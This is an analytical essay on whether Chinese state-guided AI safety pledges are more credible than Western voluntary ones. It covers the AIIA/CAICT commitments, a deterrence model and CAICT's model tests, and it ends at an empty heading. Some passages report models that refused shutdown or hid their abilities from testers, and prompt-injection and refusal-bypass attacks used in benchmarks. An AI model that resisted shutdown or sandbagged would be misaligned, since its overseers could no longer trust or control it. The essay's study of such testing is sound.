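# Whether State Guidance Makes Chinese AI Safety Commitments More Credible Than Western Voluntary Ones

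## What makes a safety promise credible, and who organises such promises in China

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that build AI models, such as to test the models for dangerous abilities or to publish limits they will not exceed. Western companies have mostly made such promises voluntarily. Only one Chinese company was among the developers that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of promises about severe AI risks, at a summit in May 2024. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed their own pledge, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that takes guidance from a government ministry, organised the pledge.

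This is state-guided coordination, in which a government body or a government-led association initiates, drafts or supervises joint action by companies. It remains common in China. In November 2026 twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a "self-discipline convention" on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. A research institute of the same ministry led the group, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The convention's eight measures include security defences and user protection, but also faster deployment of agents in industry.

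Analysts disagree about whether state involvement makes Chinese AI safety promises more credible than Western voluntary ones. A promise is credible if others have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts its business. A promise to run tests that the company would have run anyway gives nobody a new reason to trust it.

### Two arguments about state backing

The argument that Chinese promises are more credible starts from the power of the party-state. A company that signs at a ministry's invitation must keep doing business under that government, so it has reason to comply. The government can also bring rivals together, while American companies that agree with each other to limit what they do may face antitrust problems.

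The analysts closest to this view hold only parts of it. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, wrote that the ministry's backing gives the 2024 pledge "particular weight" in China, where industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also noted that AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes later built on them. A signatory may therefore reasonably treat a pledge as an early draft of a law. However, Singer was describing the pledge's weight inside China, and did not rank Chinese promises above Western ones.

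In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia argues that Beijing's centralised authority may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions in the same article that neither government appears ready for a real loss of control. Su's argument also concerns the response to a disaster, while safety promises are meant to prevent one.

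The opposing argument starts from the same closeness between companies and government. If industry follows state priorities, companies will keep the parts of a pledge that the state cares about and can neglect the rest. Channing Lee makes nearly this case in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), published in a newsletter of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Lee describes Chinese companies' safety work as real, but writes that the most immediate constraint on a Chinese developer is usually the risk of breaking a regulation, above all one on politically sensitive content, rather than a future capability threshold. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise ranks frontier safety below development and economic growth among China's priorities.

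Chinese industry insiders object to this kind of criticism. In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), they say that their companies reduce AI risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them by Western standards. This objection has some force against critics who look only for Western-style documents, but less against those who ask whether anyone checks that the companies keep their promises.

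Chinese safety promises are hard to assess partly because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and official documents seldom separate the two. The China analyst Matt Sheehan found that when the Communist Party called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, it historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, cites this finding. It also describes FlagEval, a testing platform run by the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose "safety and values" tests cover help with cyberattacks as well as output that harms the national image or slanders the Party.

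The Chinese word *anquan* can describe work on either content security or frontier risk. Content security means controlling what a model outputs, including politically forbidden material. Frontier risk is severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A company could therefore filter political content thoroughly, never test whether its models can help with weapons, and still truthfully report in Chinese that it works hard on *anquan*.

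### Keeping a promise and showing that it was kept

A company may keep a promise without outsiders being able to tell. SCSP notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If so, DeepSeek may be doing what it promised, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

Verification, a check by someone other than the company making the promise, closes this gap. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls verification tools essential where trust is scarce, because they let companies demonstrate that they are following through. It adds that the science is at an early stage and that nobody yet knows quite what is technically possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to internal models and logs. China has proposed nothing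 similar, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), though its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

How much proof a company needs depends on whom it wants to convince. A regulator that can demand documents may accept proof in private. The public needs published evidence or a tester it trusts. Rival companies want evidence before they accept the drawbacks of restraint themselves.

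Foreign governments are the hardest audience to convince, and state backing can make a promise less credible to them. An assurance from a Chinese ministry may convince a company in Hangzhou but count for little in Washington, where officials will suspect the ministry of protecting its own industry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that close cooperation between American AI companies and their government can likewise reinforce Beijing's belief that the companies belong to the national-security state.

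### A simple deterrence test

The two arguments are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a promise. Let *p* be the chance that someone notices the breach, *q* the chance that the enforcer then chooses to act, and *L* the penalty. The expected penalty is the product of the last three, and a company that cares only about expected gains and losses keeps its promise if

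*p* × *q* × *L* > *g*.

The numbers below are invented. They show how the test works and measure nothing. In each case *g* is 10.

| Promise | *p* | *q* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L* | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western voluntary promise | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 4 | No |
| State-backed promise on content | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 72 | Yes |
| State-backed promise on frontier risk | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | No |

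The Western figures represent a setting where journalists, researchers and staff notice a fair number of breaches, but the worst consequence is usually embarrassment. Both Chinese rows have the same large penalty because the same state backs both promises. They differ in whether anyone is looking for breaches and whether the state wants to act on them.

If the Chinese state became certain to punish every frontier-risk breach it noticed, *q* would rise to 1 and the expected penalty to 10, which only equals the gain. Political will alone would therefore not be enough while detection stays at 0.1. Better detection could be enough without more political will, because at *q* = 0.2 the promise holds once *p* passes 0.5. The Western promise fails because the penalty itself is small, so even perfect detection would bring the expected penalty only to 10.

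The ranking of the two failing promises also changes easily. If *q* for the Chinese frontier-risk promise rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its expected penalty becomes 5, slightly above the Western 4. The two sides therefore disagree largely about the real values of *p* and *q* for frontier risk. State power mostly determines *L*, which they have the least reason to dispute.

The test leaves out several reasons why companies keep promises. Some founders and researchers believe in what they signed and would keep to it without an enforcer. Reputation also matters because customers, investors and prospective staff can punish a company without any legal power, although one could count some of that in *L*.

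Assurance that rivals will comply can lower or raise the gain from breaking a promise, depending on the company's motive. Suppose that 7 of the gain of 10 comes from fear of losing the market to competitors who do not hold back. If the company can be sure that they will hold back, *g* falls to 3 and even the Western promise, with an expected penalty of 4, holds. This is the strongest part of the case for state-guided coordination, since a ministry might supply such assurance without punishing anyone. However, it works only for companies that break promises out of fear. A company that wants to get ahead gains more from breaking its promise when all its rivals keep theirs, so coordination without policing increases its temptation to do so.

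### An enforcer that nobody can bind

The discussion so far has assumed that the enforcer's priorities are fixed, but political economists have long worried about what happens when they are not. According to the classic source, a 1989 article by Douglass North and Barry Weingast on seventeenth-century England, a ruler strong enough to enforce everyone else's promises has trouble making believable promises of its own. The Stuart kings could take property and delay repaying loans, so lenders had little reason to trust a royal promise. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained control over public finance and the Crown could no longer easily go back on its word, so the government could borrow far more.

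Chinese AI policy has changed direction often enough to make this a practical worry. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment divide the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020, Beijing invested heavily and regulated little. From 2020 to late 2022, it cracked down on technology companies, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion and suspending Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute. Then ChatGPT appeared, the economy slowed, and the government eased its controls. A draft regulation in April 2023 required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, but regulators softened the final version that July after scholars and companies objected. The fourth period began in early 2025 with the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, which raised the leadership's confidence while the economy stayed weak. The researchers argue that these shifts occur because China's leaders favour growth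 when they feel technologically behind and reassert control when they feel strong.

These swings affect *q* much more than *L*. The Alibaba fine leaves little doubt that Beijing can hurt a company, but a developer deciding whether to honour a frontier-risk promise in two years' time has to guess whether Beijing will then want to punish a breach. Content promises are less exposed because the same regulator kept control of information even while other rules loosened, according to the Carnegie researchers.

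*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty with China might fail, describes a slower way for commitments to weaken. Regulators in a one-party state lack independence, so central officials, local governments and companies can all pressure them. In the essay's scenario, regulators follow a treaty at first, then gradually adjust or sidestep its requirements under pressure from AI companies and local officials. A domestic pledge would presumably be easier to sidestep than a treaty.

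The United States is also an inconsistent enforcer. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing body for AI models, four days into the job. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations, according to Asia Society. Independent courts and regulators can hold an American government to a law it has come to dislike, but they have much less power to enforce a voluntary promise that isn't written into law.

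### Which Chinese bodies can punish and which can only persuade

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the clearest power to punish. It is the country's main online censorship office and its lead regulator of generative AI services. Companies need its review before they offer a generative AI product to the public, a process that "resembles a licensing regime", according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judges that the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which suggests that the office watches most closely for politically sensitive content.

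The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is behind the 2024 pledge. It handles industrial policy and technical standards, and it can make binding rules, such as those it issued with CAC on labelling AI-generated content. It is much less clear what MIIT could do to a company that broke a frontier-risk pledge, since the pledge is self-regulation and not a rule. MIIT also has a strong interest in AI adoption. SCSP places CAC on the side of "control" in Chinese AI policy and MIIT on the side of "speed", while warning that the distinction blurs in practice. MIIT is central to a national plan to bring adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That target may make it hesitate to punish a company for releasing a model too soon.

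Two bodies below MIIT organise these promises. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the ministry's think tank and has tested AI systems since 2018. Its tests check for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", and a few check for "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. Companies take part at least partly because a good score helps them sell. CAICT also manages AIIA, whose members include companies and universities. Neither body can fine anyone. Their influence comes from access to the ministry and from the chance that a pledge will later become regulation.

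TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under CAC's guidance and writes the documents that set out what *anquan* means in technical terms. Its guidance matters most when a regulator relies on it. In early 2024 TC260 encouraged developers to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement but specified no tests, and a later draft of a more authoritative national standard omitted the passage. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) returns to these risks, describing models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities from testers. It lists industry self-discipline alongside government supervision as a governance tool, and names promoting AI innovation and development as the first priority.

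The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has the least power over companies. It launched in February 2025 around an AI summit in Paris, where a speaker presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Several members test models, but the network itself does not. In 2025 it dealt mainly with foreign counterparts and, AI Frontiers reported, had no dedicated staff or budget.

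Asia Society calls the resulting problem an "expertise-authority gap", and finds it in the United States as well. The people who know how to test a frontier model seldom have the authority to stop its release, and the officials who have that authority lack the skill to test. In the deterrence test, *p* therefore depends largely on one set of institutions, while *q* and *L* depend on another. The Chinese state has begun to build more testing capacity of its own. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Chinese authorities had started work on a safety benchmark for AI models that addresses data leaks and hallucinations, among other concerns.

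## The Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched the Chinese AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, and CAICT announced them. One English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), consists of a preamble, six commitments and a list of signatories. The preamble presents the pledge as industry self-regulation, "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but names no overseer and sets no penalty.

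Six of the seventeen first signatories are large technology companies or parts of them: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. Four are younger developers of language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Another five are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360. The last two, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, belong to state-owned groups.

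Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun are both well-known developers, but neither is on the list. Either the alliance never invited them, or they declined, which would mean that refusing was easier than the argument from state power implies.

### The six commitments and what would breach them

Under the first commitment, each company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team and manages risks from development through to deployment. A company with no such leader or team would clearly be in breach. Companies have much more discretion over the rest of the commitment. They must define their own "risk baselines", which should be "realistic" according to the English text. The Chinese wording, kept in the 2025 revision, is closer to baselines that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求). Since each company judges its own needs, a very lenient baseline would still comply.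 Companies must also take "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models, but the text gives no examples.

The second commitment is to test models before every release or update, using red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Releasing a model without red-teaming it would be the clearest breach of any commitment in the document. However, the text doesn't require a model to achieve any particular result. The tests should prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, but the list doesn't include weapons or cyberattacks. A company could therefore find in testing that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, release it anyway and still have kept this commitment.

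The second commitment also does not require companies to publish their safety test results, so outsiders would rarely notice a breach. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and some of the releases predate the pledge.

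The third and fourth commitments deal with ordinary cybersecurity and are the most concrete. Companies promise to detect data poisoning, the planting of corrupted material in a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt the data they handle in operation, restrict access to it and stop models from leaking private information. For infrastructure, they promise regular penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses, and a plan for responding to incidents. A company that stored its users' files unencrypted, or had no incident plan, would be in breach. The text doesn't define "regular", but an auditor could check most of the rest in a few days. Companies also have strong reasons of their own to keep these promises, because a leak would expose their business secrets and drive away customers.

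The fifth commitment, on transparency, is the only one that an outsider can check without the company's help. Signatories must disclose how they govern safety, describe what their models can and cannot do, and inform the public of potential risks. A company that released a model without any of this information would breach the commitment. But companies may disclose these risks in model documentation, a service agreement or some other form, so a general sentence in the terms of service might be enough.

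The sixth commitment, on frontier research, is the hardest to breach. Companies promise to assess risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied AI (AI that operates robots and other machines). They also promise to share their findings. A company would clearly breach the commitment only if it did no such research or shared none of it.

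None of the six commitments mentions politically forbidden content. This counts against the simplest form of the opposing argument, that Chinese safety pledges are content control under another name. Binding rules already covered such content, so the state had little need for a pledge on it. The text emphasises the security of data and systems, which two of the six commitments address, while only part of one addresses severe harm from the most capable models.

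### How the text compares with the Seoul commitments

In January 2025, Singer compared the pledge with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises, some in identical words. Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. The main provisions compare as follows.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named leader and a specialised team | Assigned roles and internal governance |
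| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Red-teaming and risk assessment, aimed at severe threats |
| Data and infrastructure | Two detailed commitments | Less detailed provisions |
| Open-source release | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific provision |
| Transparency | Capabilities, limitations and risks | Capabilities and limitations, and how the company carries out its promises |
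| Research | Frontier safety and social challenges | Much the same |
| Red lines | "Risk baselines" that each company sets | Published thresholds for intolerable risk |
| Response to a crossed line | General processes for reducing risk | Explicit steps, in the extreme not developing or deploying the model |

The last two rows matter most for credibility. A red line is a level of risk or ability that a company declares unacceptable in advance. If a new model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, a Seoul signatory should already have published whether this crosses its threshold and what it will do in response, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its words. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge should have tested the model and have some process for handling risks, but it has never promised to hold the model back. Companies set their own standards under both pledges,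 but the Chinese one does not require them to publish those standards or act on them in any particular way.

Singer offers an economic explanation for the missing red lines. The Chinese government wants AI to boost growth, and it wants to show that its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies is over. Red lines might have looked like a return to heavy regulation. The mix of signatories may be another reason. A threshold for help with biological weapons is highly relevant to DeepSeek but hardly relevant to a mobile operator or a face-recognition company such as Megvii. An alliance that wants them all to sign will tend to choose wording that suits all of them.

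Singer did not treat the Chinese text as a rejection of the Seoul commitments. China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort, because an idea has more lasting legitimacy in Chinese politics if people can trace it to Chinese roots. In 2023 the government announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the first international AI safety summit. Singer therefore hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit of February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI did so, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*. Zhipu had signed in May 2024, so three of the seventeen companies had now signed the Seoul commitments.

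### The revision of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui presented a revised pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Yu heads CAICT and is secretary-general of AIIA. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second MIIT think tank took part in the launch.

In the 2024 preamble "we" meant the companies, but in the 2025 version it means CnAISDA's research institutions and think tanks, led by CAICT, which launch the commitments. These organizations adopt the commitments as "our code of conduct", although most of the duties make sense only for a company that builds and sells models. The companies' names appear separately, on a website that CAICT and AIIA set up.

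The change of sponsor brought the pledge a little closer to the central government. At the same session Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under China's main economic planning agency, confirmed that institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an issue of the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, no official had said so publicly before. It is less clear that the change of sponsor put more pressure on companies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, argue that CnAISDA lets China take part in international discussions without imposing binding frontier safety requirements on its own developers. A difference between the Chinese and English versions of the revised preamble fits their reading. In the Chinese version, self-discipline is a key to winning the trust of society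 (社会信任), but in the English version it is the trust of "the international community".

The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now goes beyond research and commits companies to preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing more closely how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI regards this as a broader commitment but points out that it no longer mentions agents or embodied AI and does not define the frontier risks it covers. The revision strengthened the language on misuse but removed the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the pledge's only direct reference to AI that people cannot control. A general promise to prevent frontier risks may still cover loss of control, but a company could reasonably conclude that it does not.

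A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. Signatories promise to join global discussions on AI safety, share good practice and help the public learn about AI. An active company could probably break this promise only by refusing all foreign contact.

Other events at the conference complicate Singer's explanation for the missing red lines. At the session that launched the revision, Yu, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, also released a framework written with Concordia AI that sets out red lines and early warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and self-replication. An accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed those lines. Chinese state-backed institutions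 were therefore willing to publish red lines, but they did not ask companies to commit to them. Singer's explanation still holds if the government is more reluctant to place obligations on companies than to accept the idea of red lines.

Five more companies had joined by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. This raised the total to 22, but none of the five was a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot AI and StepFun had still not joined, although StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo had just signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that called for verifiable red lines.

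The pledge does not appear to have changed in 2026. The headlines of *AI Safety in China* from May to October mention no new version, and in February China Daily, summarising an international report on AI safety, still gave the number of companies as 17. Chinese industry bodies have instead produced new pacts on narrower subjects. In July 2026 an internet industry association released one on how AI agents handle personal information (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). Its first 31 signatories included Tencent, Baidu and Meituan (Sina, *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范*, 2026). The CAICT-led convention of November 2026 also concerns agents, and one of its eight measures is better internal oversight of autonomous algorithms. Chinese self-regulation therefore covers agents again, a year after the main pledge dropped them, but it mostly addresses privacy,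 security and interoperability.

### How much weight the ministry's backing adds

Singer argues that the pledge carries weight in China because of the explicit ties between industry and government there, but calls the official backing for the text itself "implicit". Companies know that a ministry that has issued no order of its own can let a pledge fade without reversing itself. If the pledge follows government priorities, so do its gaps, and a company that reads it as a message from MIIT will learn that officials care about data security and pre-release testing but have not asked for red lines. Ministry backing can only make companies more likely to keep the promises in the text, which do not include withholding a dangerous model.

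CAICT, which published the commitments, also asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. CAICT evidently knew how Western companies write thresholds and wanted Chinese companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, but it did not require signatories to report.

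### Whether AIIA pledges turn into law

The prospect of future regulation may do more than the ministry's present backing to make companies comply. Singer cites the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge of 2019 and 2020 as a precedent. He traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms (in effect since March 2022) and deepfakes (since January 2023) to recommendations that AIIA groups under CAICT officials made alongside that pledge.

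The order of events fits this claim, but the rules had other likely causes. Chinese regulators were already acting against the products concerned. In April 2018 they forced ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app, over vulgar content. In November 2019, while AIIA's groups were still at work, CAC and two other agencies issued rules that required platforms to label audio and video faked with deep learning. CAC also led the work on both later regulations, while AIIA answers to MIIT, which co-signed them. Official worry about online content quite possibly produced both the pledge and the rules.

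A specific duty that appeared in AIIA's recommendations before any regulator's draft would be better evidence that the recommendations shaped the rules. The 2022 rules contain several duties precise enough to trace, such as a registry of algorithms and an option for users to turn off algorithmic recommendations. Testimony from the officials who wrote the rules would also help. Singer's article includes neither. Singer also credits AIIA's recommendations, not the companies' signatures, with shaping the rules. CAICT's experts may well have influenced the regulators, but they could have done so even if no company had signed anything.

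If AIIA pledges regularly come before regulation, a company that complies early saves itself trouble later, whether or not the pledges cause the regulation. But the precedent is a single episode, and a fair test would also count the pledges that no regulation followed. The episode also concerned news feeds, which the CAC, China's main censorship office, had strong reasons to regulate. If shared official concern produced both the pledge and the rules, then the 2024 commitments on data security are good candidates for regulation, but the commitment on frontier research won't become regulation until a regulator cares about it as much as the CAC cared about news feeds. Expecting regulation can even weaken a pledge, since it gives companies a reason to keep the wording loose.

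It is too early to say whether the 2024 pledge will follow the same course. The earlier rules took effect two to three years after AIIA's work, which would put any similar rules in 2027. In March 2025 China's legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Technical standards may arrive sooner than a law. MIIT set up an AI standards committee in the same month as the pledge, and by the following March it had drafted plans for standards on risk classification, interpretability and agent safety, to be finished within two to three years.

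## How the Chinese commitments have been checked

Most of the public evidence on whether companies keep the Chinese pledge comes from CAICT, the think tank that drafted it. CAICT has collected the signatories' own descriptions of what they do, and it separately tests AI models for safety. This work does not yet verify that companies keep the pledge, because CAICT has reported no check on whether the descriptions are true, and its tests measure how models behave, while most of the pledge is about companies' procedures.

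### What the companies disclosed

In early 2025, the think tank CAICT asked signatories how they were carrying out the pledge and requested details of their safety teams and the datasets they use to evaluate models, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT's report on AI safety governance, says that 18 companies disclosed their measures in July 2025. CAICT and AIIA published the results on a website as 43 typical practices, sorted under the six commitments. The practices cover how companies organise safety teams, set risk baselines, red-team models and respond to incidents, among other things.

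The pledge had 17 signatories at first and 22 by July 2025, and 18 of those 22 disclosed something, which is why accounts of the pledge give different numbers of companies. The other four signatories disclosed nothing in that round, and CAICT's report neither names them nor mentions any consequence for them.

Concordia AI looked at the website soon after its launch and found the entries "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies. The 43 entries can hardly be a full account of what the 18 companies do, since one practice per company under each commitment would have produced 108. An outsider can't check the promise to test before every release from a general description of how a company runs its red team. A more useful entry would name a model and give the dates of its red-teaming and release, along with the main findings.

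The exercise still has some value because a company that tells a ministry's think tank about its safety team creates a record. Officials can check that record later, and a false entry would embarrass the company if they found it.

CAICT treats such checks as a task for the future. In its January 2026 report, it suggests that industry pledges, trials in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties could support practical testing, which would help ensure that companies' disclosures are true and their measures effective. It had named testing as a next step when it launched the revised pledge six months earlier. The report describes an example CAICT could follow, in which Singapore's AI Verify Foundation had companies from several countries test their systems under a shared framework and then published a report on common problems and good practice.

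### The dispute over DeepSeek

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, the revision of July 2025. If DeepSeek had refused to renew its pledge, that would seriously weaken the argument that Chinese companies cannot easily turn down a state-backed pledge. A reader commented under the article that the claim about DeepSeek's absence was highly misleading. The reader said that the second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

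Research institutions and think tanks launched the revised text, and CAICT counts company signatures only for the 2024 pledge, so DeepSeek could not have stood out by failing to sign the revision. It had not left the original pledge either, since Concordia AI describes the five new companies as joining the original 17. The revision is a full set of seven commitments rather than a work plan, and two of them differ from anything in the 2024 text.

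The documents do not show whether DeepSeek made a disclosure in July 2025, because CAICT gives the number of companies that did but not their names. At most four of the original 17 companies disclosed nothing, so DeepSeek probably disclosed something, but the totals do not show what.

### CAICT's model tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, in April 2024. It built the tests through AIIA with more than 30 organisations. CAICT says the tests contain over a million items and use more than 20 attack methods, such as prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in the text a model reads. The original benchmark covered legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics.

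Companies choose whether to take part. For the first batch of 2026, CAICT invited them to register their models for tests in June and July and said it would then issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated. Ding credits this partly to AIIA, which brings companies into the tests.

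The same closeness makes CAICT a less independent examiner. It runs the alliance that many of the tested companies belong to. In its January 2026 report, it also thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance and support. Companies can also choose to register the product most likely to earn a certificate.

CAICT has nevertheless published some unflattering results. In July 2025 it rated 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It judged the risk controllable in one model, low in three, medium in nine and high in two. CAICT built its coding tests by taking code from open-source projects, turning it into risky tasks and adding attacks meant to get past a model's refusals. The test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages.

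Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the full results, which came out in November 2025. People without expertise who asked for code in plain language obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. They resisted 53.7% of the time when testers gave them existing code and asked for a malicious rewrite. Help with cyberattacks is a frontier risk, so these tests are evidence that Chinese state-backed testers look for more than forbidden content.

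However, CAICT anonymised most of the individual results, so readers know how many models each company had in the test but not which two were high risk. Eleven models were rated medium or high risk, and DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must be among the eleven. DeepSeek could have made both of the high-risk models or neither. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also keeps customers from knowing which models are riskiest and limits the harm a bad result does to a company's reputation.

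CAICT and Ant Group named DeepSeek's R1 as the subject of a joint test. ChinAI reports that the test found sensitive categories in 6% of the model's reasoning processes, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. CAICT did not name the Chinese reasoning model whose harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. Two cases are too few to show that CAICT is more willing to name companies for content risks than for other risks.

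### What happened to the high-risk models

Neither Concordia AI nor ChinAI reports that a company repaired or withdrew either of the two high-risk models, or that anyone was penalized. CAICT's January 2026 report explains how the coding tests work but does not follow up on the ratings. Withdrawing an open-source model would have had limited effect, because people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The developers may have fixed the weaknesses in later versions, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing which models to compare.

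The pledge requires companies to red-team a model before release but does not require any particular result. A risk rating alone therefore cannot show whether a company kept the pledge, because a model could be red-teamed and still be rated high-risk, or receive a low rating without having been red-teamed. Verifying the pledge would require checking the company's internal test records and comparing their dates with the release date. CAICT has published nothing of that kind.

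### What the tests left out, and the 2026 expansion

CAICT's published tests became narrower after the first round. The 2024 benchmark included questions about whether a model seeks power, but the May 2025 update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. CAICT later reported hallucination rates above 10% for all 15 models in its results. Ding first took the May update as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking to a single subject, but corrected this after finding the coding tests. Even with those included, the published results for 2025 did not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

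In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon. It still called for long-term monitoring. The same report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which the Concordia AI newsletter described as surprising because the head of CAICT had warned about them in July. CAICT also observed that Chinese tests concentrate more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. This description of Chinese testing is close to what critics of the Chinese pledge allege.

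In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark, which adds tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls it the most comprehensive overhaul yet. The first results of 2026 covered only AI agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories announced for the first half of the year ranged from coding models and AI smartphones to companies' platforms for developing large models, but included only some of the new risks.

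The Chinese response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, suggests that testing can move faster when officials see an immediate danger. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March. AIIA began collecting good practices and running security tests focused on cloud providers. But OpenClaw was already a security problem for users, and officials have no comparable stream of incidents to react to for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

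Outside the state, Concordia AI also evaluates models independently through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to *AI Safety in China*. Such monitoring makes people more likely to notice a dangerous model, but like CAICT's tests, it examines the finished model and can't show whether the developer kept its promise to red-team.

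### What the rules require of frontier developers

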